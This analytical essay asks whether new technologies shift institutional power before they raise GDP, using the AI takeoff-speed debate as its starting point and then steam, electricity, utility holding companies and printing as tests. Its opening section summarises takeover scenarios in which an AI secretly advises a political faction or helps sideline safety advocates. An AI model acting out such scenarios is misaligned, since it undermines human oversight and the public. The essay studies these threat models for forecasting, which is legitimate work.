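# Do Transformative Technologies Shift Institutional Power Before They Raise Measured Output?

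## What the claim says and how history can test it

A new technology can raise output, so that the same number of people produce more. It can also shift power, such as a state's ability to collect taxes in a distant province or a church's ability to keep a book out of circulation. Steam engines, printing presses, railroads, telegraphs and computers all did some of each, though not always at the same time. Economists measure output by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, and its sum over all countries is gross world product. Power has no comparable yearly figure, so people tend to use GDP to judge whether a technology has begun to matter. Forecasters of artificial intelligence disagree about whether they should.

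### The forecasting dispute

The disagreement concerns "takeoff", the passage from AI as a small influence on the world to AI as an overwhelming one. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed calling takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. The world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four takes 19% a year. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be unmistakable in the output statistics before the most dramatic stage began.

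Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a poor version of a machine is easier to build than a good one, and a poor version of artificial general intelligence (a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do) would have almost as large an effect as a good one. The poor versions should therefore have remade the economy by the time a good one arrives. He counts nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

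In its general form, the rule is that any doubling of output over *n* years should follow an earlier doubling over 4*n* years or fewer. The historical record mostly fits this. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checks the rule against estimates of gross world product going back to 10,000 BC and lists only two apparent exceptions, both of which ended by 3000 BC, in a period when the estimates are sparse. But the rule concerns only the growth of output, so it doesn't determine when power changes hands.

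Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author on that check, made this gap central to his objection a few months later in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo 2020). He argued that forecasters should care less about GDP and more about a "point of no return", the day after which people can do little more to make AI less dangerous. For technology in general, it is the time after which people have lost most of their ability to change how a transition ends. He thought this day could come years before world output grew noticeably faster than usual, meaning something like 9% a year or more.

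His reasoning starts from the fact that faster growth is an effect of what AI systems can do. The point of no return would also be an effect of what they can do, but the two effects need not depend on the same abilities, and each follows its abilities after a delay of its own. The date of either effect is thus a sum:

date of effect = date when the necessary abilities arrive + delay before they take effect

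The point of no return and the acceleration of output would coincide only if both terms matched or their differences cancelled. Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on whoever expects that. This seems right, but it establishes only that the dates will probably differ and gives no reason to think that power shifts first. For that he needs particular scenarios, and he lists several.

In one scenario, an AI system secretly advises a political faction. It might be worth running even at a million dollars a day, whereas automating jobs across the economy requires systems cheaper than the workers they replace. New products also need testing and factories, and they have to displace established firms, while a political or military takeover might need none of this. In another scenario, rival superpowers keep their best AI research off the market, so the technology shapes the contest between them while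 little of it reaches the civilian economy. In a third, which involves no takeover, a company or government that dismisses the dangers of AI uses its latest systems to win the public argument about safety, and the people who would have insisted on safeguards lose their influence.

Kokotajlo cautioned that the arguments are not conclusive and that the point of no return might coincide with the acceleration of output or come years after it. In a later comment he said that the point of no return would probably come first. He also reported that Christiano remained unconvinced. Christiano replied that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, leaving months or years for one generation to lift the economy before a substantially better one exists.

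Another objection is that there are many more ways to be useful than ways to seize control, so some acceleration in output should come first. Kokotajlo, in the version of *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, replied with a hypothetical case in which output accelerates only once machines have taken over 30% of human tasks. By then, he thought, they might well have mastered whatever tasks a point of no return requires. That is possible, but the 30% is a supposition, and the exchange contains no evidence about which tasks come first, so both sides need to look to history.

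### The conquest precedent

Kokotajlo's main historical example is the European empires. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, had already examined three Iberian commanders who won control over far larger societies, though he warned that he was not a historian and was unsure how they had managed it. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. By 1700, in Kokotajlo's account, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. Gross world product still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth increased substantially only around 1850. He concluded that Europe's dominance was almost assured long before growth in world output accelerated.

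The example is less clear-cut than this, partly because much of the conquest came later. According to Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe*, a summary of work by the economic historian Philip Hoffman, Europeans conquered or colonized more than 80% of the world between 1492 and 1914. The British East India Company took control of Bengal only after the battle of Plassey in 1757, and most of Africa fell after 1880. In 1700 the Mughal and Qing emperors still ruled a large part of humanity. Calling the outcome clear by then is a judgment made in hindsight.

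It is also not obvious which technology the example is about. Hoffman, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World*, credits gunpowder weapons, which suited fighting at a distance. He traces Europe's lead in them to military competition among rulers, which he models as a winner-take-all tournament. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *The Rise of Europe*, attribute the opening of the ocean routes to changes in hulls, rigging and navigation that Portuguese sailors pioneered. The political scientist Jason Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, thinks military technology mattered little before industrialization. He argues that Europe's expeditions overseas lacked the weapons, tactics and war-making states that historians call its "military revolution", and that Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to the powerful states they met. In the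 Americas, epidemics account for much of the rest of their success.

Steam power and coal did far more to raise world output around 1850 than any mixture of ships, guns, allies and disease. The precedent therefore compares the political effect of one group of technologies with the economic effect of another. Kokotajlo partly recognized this when he wondered whether AI might correspond to the steam engine, and computers and the internet to ships and navigation. He could reply that his argument predicts power and growth will come from different abilities. But then the example shows only that power can change hands on a vast scale while world output barely grows. It does not show that a single technology delivers power early and growth late, which a forecaster watching one technology needs to know.

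World output is also a poor measure of what the conquerors gained, because conquest moves wealth from some people to others and a world total offsets the gains against the losses. In a table that Acemoglu and his colleagues compile from Angus Maddison's estimates, income per head in the five main Atlantic trading nations (Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain) rose by half between 1500 and 1700, from 721 to 1,079 constant dollars. For Europe, India and China taken together, it rose only from 608 to 622, because the large Asian populations, whose incomes were flat, outweighed the Atlantic gain. Acemoglu and his colleagues call such early figures no more than educated guesses, and the estimates exist only for 1500, 1600 and 1700. The conquests of Mexico and Peru and the first measured rise in Atlantic incomes both fall in the sixteenth century, so data spaced a hundred years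 apart cannot show which came first.

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader made a similar point using population, a fair stand-in for output when most additional output went to feeding additional people. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo answered that he had chosen 1700 because it was the first date in his own series at which an observer might suspect a new, faster kind of growth, and the point of no return had already passed by then. That answer moves the turn in world output from about 1850 to about 1700, which shortens the gap between the point of no return and that turn by a century and a half. By the end of the exchange, Kokotajlo accepted that the case supported a disconnect between output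 and the point of no return less than he had thought.

For England there is now a better series. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin*, infer productivity from wages and population. In a farming economy with a fixed amount of land, more workers mean lower wages, and their model writes this (in logarithms) as

*w* = φ − α*l* + *a*

where *w* is the real wage, *l* the number of workers, *a* productivity, φ a constant and α the rate at which extra workers push wages down. The Black Death helps to pin down α, because it cut the population sharply for reasons unrelated to wages. What wages do beyond that must come from *a*. By 1630 England had returned almost exactly to the combination of wages and population it had known in 1300, so productivity cannot have risen much in between. After that, wages and population climbed together. The authors estimate no productivity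 growth before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The method assumes that employers paid workers what their labour added to output, which the authors themselves regard as a strong assumption for preindustrial England.

Kokotajlo's story of conquest fits Spain much better than it fits Britain in India. English productivity began to rise around 1600, a century and a half before the East India Company took Bengal, so Britain's economic gain came first. The economic historians Stephen Broadberry and Bishnupriya Gupta also trace Britain's lead over India to a time before British rule. In an article that DeLong (2026) cross-posted, they argue that this lead was more than a side-effect of American silver and point to Britain's large sector in trade, banking, insurance and manufacturing. The Spanish crown, by contrast, gained an empire without much general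 enrichment at home, then or for a long time after. Spain held Mexico and Peru by the 1530s, yet its population grew only slightly faster over the next two centuries (0.13% a year) than over the previous five (0.11%), and Acemoglu and his colleagues find only limited growth there.

### What counts as power and what counts as a gain

*Institutional power* is the ability of an organization, such as a state, firm, church or party, to make others comply, set rules, or take resources from rivals. *Organizational advantage* is a lead in what an organization can do per person or per unit of money. In 1700 the East India Company had an advantage in ships and credit, but it traded in Bengal by permission of the Mughal authorities. From 1765 it had the institutional power to collect Bengal's taxes. An advantage may turn into power, as it did there, or competitors may copy it within a few years, leaving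 the power ranking unchanged.

*State capacity* is a government's ability to carry out its policies across its territory, for instance to tax, inspect and gather information. A king may have the legal right to tax every village but no officials to send there. A technology that helps him count or reach villages raises his state capacity even if no law changes.

*Productivity* is output relative to the inputs used to produce it. The simplest measure is output per hour of work. *Total factor productivity*, which Bouscasse and his colleagues estimate, is the output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. GDP can rise without any change in productivity if more people work. A *general-purpose technology* is one that keeps improving, spreads to many uses and prompts further inventions, as steam, electricity and computing did. Such technologies tend to raise productivity late, since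 firms must first reorganize around them. Replying to Kokotajlo, Matthew Barnett quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt as saying that output may even fall at first.

### The dating test

Testing the claim on a given technology requires two dates. The *power date* is when a shift in institutional power is first documented, and the *gain date* is when an economic gain is first measurable. Neither is the date of invention. Each power date also needs an identified winner and loser, because a technology can help several parties at once. In the Atlantic case, the Spanish crown gained from American conquest in the sixteenth century, while English merchants gained against their own king in the seventeenth.

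Besides dates, a test needs a *level of measurement* for the gain in output: a firm or city, a sector, or a whole economy. A power shift between two states should be compared with those states' output, and a power shift inside an industry with that industry's output. Comparing the conquest of Mexico with gross world product nearly guarantees that power will seem to shift first, because a gain takes longer to show in a large total than in a small one.

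Each date also needs a causal study to separate the technology's effect from that of the period. Rich countries may have traded more because they were rich. Acemoglu and his colleagues deal with this by replacing actual trade with the ratio of a country's Atlantic coastline to its land area, which merchants could not alter, and they find a similar pattern of growth. Their explanation is that profits from Atlantic trade were small relative to GDP but made a narrow group of merchants very rich. Where the crown was already weak, as in England and the Netherlands, those merchants forced limits on royal power, and growth followed. Where the crown controlled the trade, as in Spain and Portugal, it kept the profits and no such limits followed. On this account, power shifts after merchants get rich but before national output grows. Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of English productivity growth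 almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which established Parliament's authority over the crown. That puts the start of growth before the shift in power, though they allow that the later reforms may have mattered for subsequent growth.

Institutional power may shift before measured output rises, after it, or at the same time. In some cases the records will be too coarse to show the order, as with Atlantic incomes in the sixteenth century, and these cases should not be counted as simultaneous.

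The test is biased toward finding that power shifted first, and the bias is hard to remove. A treaty, a seized province or a new tax leaves a dated document at once, but an economic gain can be measured only after someone has collected the wages, prices or accounts that would reveal it. For most of history nobody was collecting them, so economic gains tend to be dated too late, especially for older technologies. Bouscasse and his colleagues, for example, had to reconstruct English productivity growth from builders' wages some four centuries after it began, and an earlier series by Gregory Clark had put English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. A finding that power shifted first is most convincing where someone could have measured an earlier gain, looked for it, and found nothing.

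## Why productivity gains arrive late: steam and electricity

Steam and electricity come close to meeting that standard. Economic historians have found that each was in use for decades while barely affecting national productivity. The time between a technology's first practical use and its visible effect on productivity statistics is its *productivity lag*. A long lag leaves time for power to shift before output rises, but doesn't guarantee that power will shift.

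### Steam in the British growth accounts

*Growth accounting* splits a country's growth into the parts due to capital, to labour and to everything else:

ΔY/Y = *s*ₖ ΔK/K + *s*ₗ ΔL/L + ΔA/A

ΔY/Y is the growth rate of output, ΔK/K that of capital (such as machines and buildings) and ΔL/L that of labour. The weights *s*ₖ and *s*ₗ are the shares of national income that capital and labour earn. Using these shares as weights assumes that competition makes firms pay for each input roughly what it adds to output. If capital earns 40% of income, 2% growth in capital adds 0.8 percentage points to growth in output. The last term, total factor productivity, is the remaining growth in output.

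The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003) adapted this method in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* to estimate steam's contribution to British growth. He counts more horsepower per worker as growth in capital, weighted by steam engines' share of national income, and cheaper horsepower as productivity growth. He measures that productivity growth through a *social saving*, which is the extra cost of doing the same work without the technology, or in this case with an older version of it, as a share of national output.

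In his figures for 1870 to 1910, for example, the annual cost of a steam horsepower in a Lancashire textile mill fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in 1900 prices, including coal, labour, interest and depreciation. By 1910 Britain had 9.659 million steam horsepower.

Saving per horsepower: £7.9 − £4.0 = £3.9

Saving for the economy: £3.9 × 9.659 million = £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP

Spread over 40 years: 1.84 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.05 percentage points of growth a year

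The growing number of engines added somewhat more, about 0.09 points a year, because income from steam engines was 2.2% of national income and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Stationary steam engines therefore added 0.14 points a year to productivity growth in an economy that was growing by between 1.4% and 2.1%. This estimate may be too high, because it counts the saving on every horsepower in use at the end of the period, and mill owners would have installed fewer engines at the 1870 price.

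Steam's contribution was smaller still in earlier periods. Crafts puts it at 0.01 points a year from 1760 to 1800, 0.02 from 1800 to 1830, 0.04 from 1830 to 1850 and 0.12 from 1850 to 1870. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not match water power until 1830, when engines still made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower, at the prices of the day |
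|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 (cost for 1910) | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 |

The high cost of steam power explains most of the delay. Watt's low-pressure engines burned a lot of coal, and steam power in the mills was no cheaper in 1830 than in 1800. Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, had built high-pressure engines early in the century, but these became economical in textile mills only after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. The coal needed for a given amount of power fell from about 12.5 pounds with Watt's engine to 5 in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any.

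When Crafts includes railways, steam's total contribution to productivity growth peaks at 0.38 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870. He therefore estimates a lag of about 80 years after Watt's patent, compared with about 40 years for electricity in the United States. The contribution from mill and mine engines alone was largest after 1870, a full century after the patent.

Crafts acknowledges that growth accounting cannot show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, since the money spent on engines might have gone into something else. He also acknowledges that it misses benefits to people who did not pay for the engines. He thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had developed all the major textile machines for other sources of power. After 1850 they may have been much larger, since better engines with a steadier flow of power made it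 easier to concentrate manufacturing in cities. Counting them would strengthen the finding that steam's effect came late, but it would not make steam the source of Britain's early growth, which Bouscasse and his colleagues estimate began around 1600.

### Electric motors and the redesigned factory

Electricity took about half as long as steam. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883, but the large productivity gains in American manufacturing came in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this delay well known in an essay on the computer and the dynamo (1991). He attributes it to how manufacturers used their motors, and *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) supplies much of the detail from engineering journals of the time.

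In a typical factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned metal shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop every machine in a room.

Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. At the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. In the 1890s some manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so one department could run while another was idle. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even a large saving did little for productivity.

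The larger gains came from fitting a motor to each machine. Because the motors could no longer share a varying load, a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as before, and the equipment usually cost more. But the owner could arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of along the shafts, and overhead cranes could move materials anywhere in the plant. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafting, so they could be lighter and need only one storey. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These reports came from firms that had already chosen motors,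 so they probably overstate what an average factory would have gained.

Most manufacturers took far longer to follow. Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899 and 25% in 1909. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. They attribute the slow start largely to the old factories. A manufacturer with a serviceable building designed around shafts could not profitably scrap it, and adding motors to the old layout captured little of the benefit. Utility electricity also did not become much cheaper in real terms until after 1914–17. When firms invested heavily in new plants in the 1920s, many could design the buildings around the motors.

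For about three decades before 1919, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, or 76% over the decade. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. Output per unit of capital had halved between 1879 and 1919, according to the figures Devine reproduces, and it then rose by half in ten years. One would expect this rise if better layouts were getting more out of the same machines and floor space.

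The labor market also changed as factories electrified. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to the general price level, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to the combination of electrification and these labor market changes, without estimating how much each contributed. They find that output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified further. A general rise in wages would not by itself produce that pattern, although growing industries may have built more new factories and so acquired more motors.

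The length of the lag depends on the starting date. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies*, start the electric era in 1894, when the Niagara Falls power station had just opened and electricity supplied about 1% of horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. They see productivity growth picking up after about 1915, which makes the lag roughly twenty years instead of forty. Steam's lag shrinks even more if it is measured from the affordable high-pressure engines of the 1840s. Much of the apparent delay in adopting steam was the time engineers needed to build a good enough engine.

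The date of the gains also depends on the level of measurement. Gains appeared in individual factories around 1900, when manufacturers were already reporting higher output from the same floor space, but in manufacturing as a whole only in the 1920s. Total factor productivity in the private economy rose much less that decade than in manufacturing, by about 22%, and in farming it rose by only 14%.

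### Spending that the statistics miss

Part of the delay may come from how statisticians measure output. When a firm reorganizes, it spends resources on training and new procedures, but national accounts seldom record the result as output. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that this omission makes a general-purpose technology look less productive than it is at first and more productive than it is later.

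Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 10,000 chairs a year. The firm decides to reorganize its workshop around electric motors and takes ten workers off production for a year to plan the new layout and train the others. It makes 9,000 chairs that year with the same 100 workers, so a statistician records a 10% fall in productivity. That figure leaves out the new layout, which the workers also produced and which the firm gave up 1,000 chairs to get.

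The next year all 100 workers return to making chairs, and the better layout lets them make 10,200. Measured productivity rises 13% in a year and ends up 2% above where it began. The extra 200 chairs are the return on the layout, but because nobody recorded the layout as capital, the statistician attributes them to productivity. If the layout lasts seven years, the extra chairs repay its cost with about 9% interest. The firm has made a fair return on an ordinary investment, and its true productivity hasn't changed. A technology that also made the workers better at their jobs would add a real gain, but the dip and rebound would remain. Plotted over time, the measurement error looks like the letter J.

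For an economy, the error in any one year is:

true growth − measured growth = (λ/*z* − 1) × (*zI*/Y) × (*g*ᵢ − *g*ₖ)

Here *z* is the price of the new equipment, and λ is its value once installed with everything that makes it useful. The first bracket is therefore the hidden investment per dollar of visible investment, the second is visible investment as a share of output, and the third is the growth rate of visible investment minus the growth rate of the existing equipment stock. If each dollar of equipment brings three dollars of hidden spending, equipment takes 2% of output, and investment grows 10 percentage points faster than the stock, official figures understate productivity growth by 3 × 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.6 percentage points a year. Once investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even though the hidden spending continues.

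This last condition matters for steam because horsepower per worker grew by between 3.9% and 5.2% a year in every period Crafts studied from 1760 to 1910. When a stock grows that steadily, investment in it must grow at a similar rate, which leaves the last bracket close to zero. Hidden spending could therefore have been large without distorting measured growth much. Electric motors are a better fit. They went from a twentieth of factory drive to more than three quarters in thirty years, so investment in them must at first have grown faster than the stock. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention electrification as a precedent, but their estimates of hidden capital start in 1961, so they don't estimate the size of the dip in factories in 1900.

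Crafts thinks there is little to explain. The puzzle behind the J-curve comes from the economist Robert Solow's remark in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In growth accounting, a technology's contribution through investment is its share of income multiplied by its growth rate. From 1800 to 1830 steam engines accounted for 0.4% of British income, so 3.9% annual growth in horsepower per worker could add only about 0.02 percentage points a year. Steam engines and railways together did not reach the share of capital that information technology had in the United States in the 1980s until the third quarter of the nineteenth century. Crafts suggests that the real paradox may be that people expected so much of computers so soon.

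The small share of steam engines in total capital seems enough to explain why steam's productivity gains came late. For electricity, the small share of motors explains the delay much better than the surge that followed. Devine estimates that driving the machinery accounted for less than a tenth of total production cost, and probably nearer a twentieth, so cheaper drive could not have raised manufacturing productivity by 76% in ten years. Most of that gain must have come from redesigning the factory, helped by changes in the workforce. A forecast made in 1910 from the share of motors in total capital would have been right for the next few years but badly wrong for the next twenty.

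### The utility holding companies

A mill owner who bought a steam engine owned his source of power, and at first most manufacturers who used electricity owned theirs too. According to Devine, manufacturers generated their own current for 60 to 70% of the motor capacity in factories between 1899 and 1909. Central power stations overtook private generation only in the following decade. After that, most factories depended on an outside supplier, and it mattered a good deal who controlled that supplier.

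Town governments at first had considerable influence over electric companies, because a typical early company served a single town under a franchise from it. As networks spread beyond town limits, the states took over regulation, and most of the early state commissions date from about 1910 to 1920. David and Wright observe that this change largely freed utilities from town control, which helped large regional networks to form and the price of power to fall. The shift of power from towns to regional utilities came before the surge in manufacturing productivity and contributed to it.

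A larger shift then came through the *holding company*, a company that exists to own controlling shares in other companies. Holding companies raised much of their money from bonds and nonvoting shares, so a small investment in voting shares could control a large amount of assets. Suppose every company raises four fifths of its funds this way and the rest from voting shares. A stake of just over $10 million then controls utilities with assets of $100 million. If a holding company owns only that stake, just over $1 million controls the holding company, and with another layer on top, about $100,000 controls everything. In 1931, owners of common stock worth less than 1% of the assets controlled five holding-company systems, according to *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a staff study by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

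Multistate utility groups had begun to form in the 1910s (Abel 1999, *Electricity Restructuring Background*), but the industry as a whole was still fragmenting. EBSCO's *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 (PUHCA)* gives about 2,800 private electric systems in 1900 and 6,500 in 1920. Consolidation came in the 1920s, when the number of companies generating electricity fell by 63%, from roughly 4,300 to 1,600 (Pérez-González 2015, *Organizational Form and Firm Performance*). Most of the holding companies were new as well, since 41 of the 57 that existed in 1935 had received their charters from 1922 to 1932. By 1929–32, three systems produced 44.5% of the electricity from privately owned utilities, and sixteen produced 76.4%.

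While this was happening, the Senate asked who controlled the industry, and the Federal Trade Commission replied in February 1927 with *Electric power industry. Control of power companies*. A second, much longer inquiry began in 1928, and Time's *Power Probe* describes its first phase as an investigation of the industry's propaganda in schools, colleges and the press. A power date of about 1927 is therefore reasonable. The holding companies gained at the expense of customers, outside investors and the state commissions that were meant to supervise the utilities.

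That puts the shift in the middle of the 1920s surge in manufacturing. Within the electricity industry, however, the economic gain came first. David and Wright date rapid gains in the efficiency of generating electricity to 1910–1920, before most of the holding companies existed. Utilities were already producing power much more cheaply when the holding companies bought them.

Holding companies gained some of their control over utilities through a real organizational advantage. Small local utilities lacked engineers and access to capital, and high-voltage lines made larger connected systems more efficient. But a booming market for the holding companies' bonds financed many of the purchases, and the Federal Trade Commission found systems that owned scattered utilities across the country with no regard for efficiency. Some charged their subsidiaries for engineering and management at profits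 of 50% to more than 300% of cost. A state commission could set the local utility's rates but had no authority over a parent company in another state that charged these fees. In 1927 the Supreme Court barred states from regulating wholesale sales of electricity across their borders, and federal regulation hardly existed.

The Depression weakened the holding companies before Congress did. They owed interest on their bonds whatever their subsidiaries earned, and 53 of them went bankrupt between 1929 and 1936. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of August 1935 then required the rest to register with the SEC and obtain its approval before issuing securities or buying other utilities. The act also barred them from borrowing from the utilities they controlled and required service companies within a group to work for its utilities at cost. Section 11, which the industry called the "death sentence",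 limited each registered holding company, with some exceptions, to a single connected system in one region and required it to remove needless layers of ownership.

The companies fought the law in court for a decade, contesting even the duty to register until the Supreme Court upheld it in 1938. The SEC began formal proceedings to break up the largest systems in 1940, the Court upheld Section 11 in 1946, and the reorganization was largely complete by 1952. In 1935 holding companies owned 86% of the operating electric utilities in Pérez-González's sample, and by 1955 more than 40% of those had become independent.

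The break-up can also be used to test whether the holding companies had earned their position by running utilities better. Simply comparing independent utilities with subsidiaries would mislead if the best utilities were the ones that became independent. The law forced holding companies with scattered subsidiaries to sell more of them, regardless of how well each was doing, so Pérez-González used a utility's distance from its parent to predict whether it would become independent. He followed 291 utilities from 1937 to 1960 and found that independence made them more productive, with lower production costs and smaller energy losses. Independent utilities also cut their prices sharply where the former parent had fought the law in court. The method assumes that distance from the parent affected a utility only by making its independence more likely, which could fail if outlying regions were growing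 faster for other reasons. If the assumption holds, the holding companies had gained power over an industry that was already becoming more productive, and kept it for years after they had begun to hold back its productivity.

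## The printing press

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, printers had opened presses in 205 European cities, and the real price of books had fallen by two thirds. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar notes in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) that economists have found no effect of the press on national productivity or income per head. Steam, by contrast, raised British productivity late, but by an amount economists can measure.

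One likely reason printing does not show up in estimates of output is that people spent very little on books. If books took 0.1% of national spending in 1500, and the same books would have cost three times as much at pre-printing prices, the social saving would be 0.2% of output. Spread over fifty years, that is 0.004 percentage points of growth a year, too little for any reconstruction of fifteenth-century output to detect. But this calculation leaves out anything readers did with what they learned.

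### Presses and city growth

Dittmar expected those wider benefits to be local. Books were heavy, fragile and sensitive to damp, and carrying them some 360 km from Lyon to Poitiers added about 20% to the price. Pamphlets and price lists travelled even less. So he compared cities, using population estimates at hundred-year intervals.

Of the 495 cities in his main comparison, 135 had a press by 1500. These cities had no statistically detectable growth advantage over the others between 1400 and 1500, but between 1500 and 1600 their growth rate was 60% higher than that of similar cities. In his direct comparison, which accounts for city size, location, universities, political status and the security of property, a city with a press ended the century about a fifth larger than a similar city without one.

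Most of the extra growth came from ports, while inland cities with presses gained little. Dittmar argues that printing spread commercial skills, which were worth most where goods could travel cheaply by water. The first known printed mathematics book, the Treviso Arithmetic of 1478, taught calculation to future merchants, and a book by Luca Pacioli gave the first published description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494. Printers issued hundreds of such manuals over the next half century. The explanation is plausible, but only 16 ports in this part of his data had early presses.

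Printers chose where to settle, and they may have chosen cities that were about to grow anyway. To deal with this, Dittmar uses distance from Mainz as an *instrumental variable*, something that affects whether a city gets a press but has no other connection with its growth. Casting durable type required a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony. Printers kept the recipe secret, and nobody published a manual on it until 1540. Almost all the early printers were Germans who had trained in Mainz or learned from someone who had, so cities near Mainz tended to get presses sooner.

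The calculation divides one effect of distance by another, both measured in logarithms:

effect of a press on growth = effect of distance on growth ÷ effect of distance on having a press = −0.03 ÷ −0.06 ≈ 0.5

With unrounded figures, the estimate is 0.58, which means a press raised a city's growth over the century by 78 percentage points. As a check, Dittmar repeated the calculation using distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none gave a significant result.

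Dittmar also checks whether distance from Mainz predicts city growth before Gutenberg, which it should not if distance mattered only through printing. He reports no significant relationship for 1400–1500, but the estimate is −0.05, larger in magnitude than the −0.03 he finds afterwards, and it is insignificant only because it is imprecise. A different version of the test gave the opposite sign. The data therefore can't rule out that cities near Mainz were already growing slightly faster.

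Even a reliable estimate of city growth would leave income uncertain, because nobody has income figures for individual cities in this period. Wage records going back to the early 1400s exist for only eight cities, and all eight got presses, so their wages can't be compared with those in cities without one. Population is a reasonable substitute up to a point. Deaths outnumbered births in early modern cities, so a city grew only if people moved there, usually for better wages or prospects.

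If a press drew a merchant away from the next town, the city with the press gained, but total output might not have changed. Dittmar estimates that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of European city growth in the sixteenth century, assuming that cities with presses did not grow at the expense of the rest. Some cities also grew because they were powerful. In the same data, a national capital ended the century about two and a half times as large as an otherwise similar city, a far bigger difference than a press made.

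### Presses and Protestantism

The Catholic Church was one of the printers' best early customers. It ordered papal bulls, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, which promised their buyers less time in purgatory. In October 1517 Martin Luther, who taught at Wittenberg in Saxony, attacked the sale of indulgences in his Ninety-five Theses. Printers in Leipzig, Nuremberg and Basel had issued his writings by the end of the year, and by 1520 his publications had sold more than 300,000 copies.

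Historians have long disagreed about whether the Reformation depended on printing. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, who wrote a classic history of books, thought the idea ridiculous. The economist Jared Rubin tested it in *Printing and Protestants* (2014) using cities in central and western Europe, also with distance from Mainz as his instrument. He found that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

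In an earlier version of the paper, Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2012), the effect falls from 52.1 points in 1530 to 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. Rubin infers that presses mattered most while the new ideas were first spreading, and that politics had more to do with where those ideas survived. Having a press did not guarantee that a city would turn Protestant. Cologne was one of the main early printing centres of the Holy Roman Empire, where the Reformation began, but it stayed Catholic.

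If distance from Mainz predicts Protestantism, as Rubin found, and Protestantism affected growth, then religion may account for some of the growth that Dittmar attributes to commercial books. Dittmar had already tested for this by adding distance from Wittenberg to his calculation as a stand-in for Protestantism, and his estimates barely changed. But the stand-in is rough, since many distant cities in Switzerland, southern Germany and England also converted.

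The number of printers in a city partly determined what they published. In *New media and competition* (2019), Dittmar and Seabold studied printing in European cities from 1454 to 1600. They report in a summary for the LSE's business blog that book prices in a city fell by 25% when one more firm entered the market. Printers who could no longer compete on price alone looked for different things to print. Dittmar and Seabold classified religious books as more Protestant or more Catholic by the wording of their titles. Protestant ideas spread further in cities where several printers were already competing just before 1517, and those cities were more likely to pass laws committing them to public schooling and poor relief.

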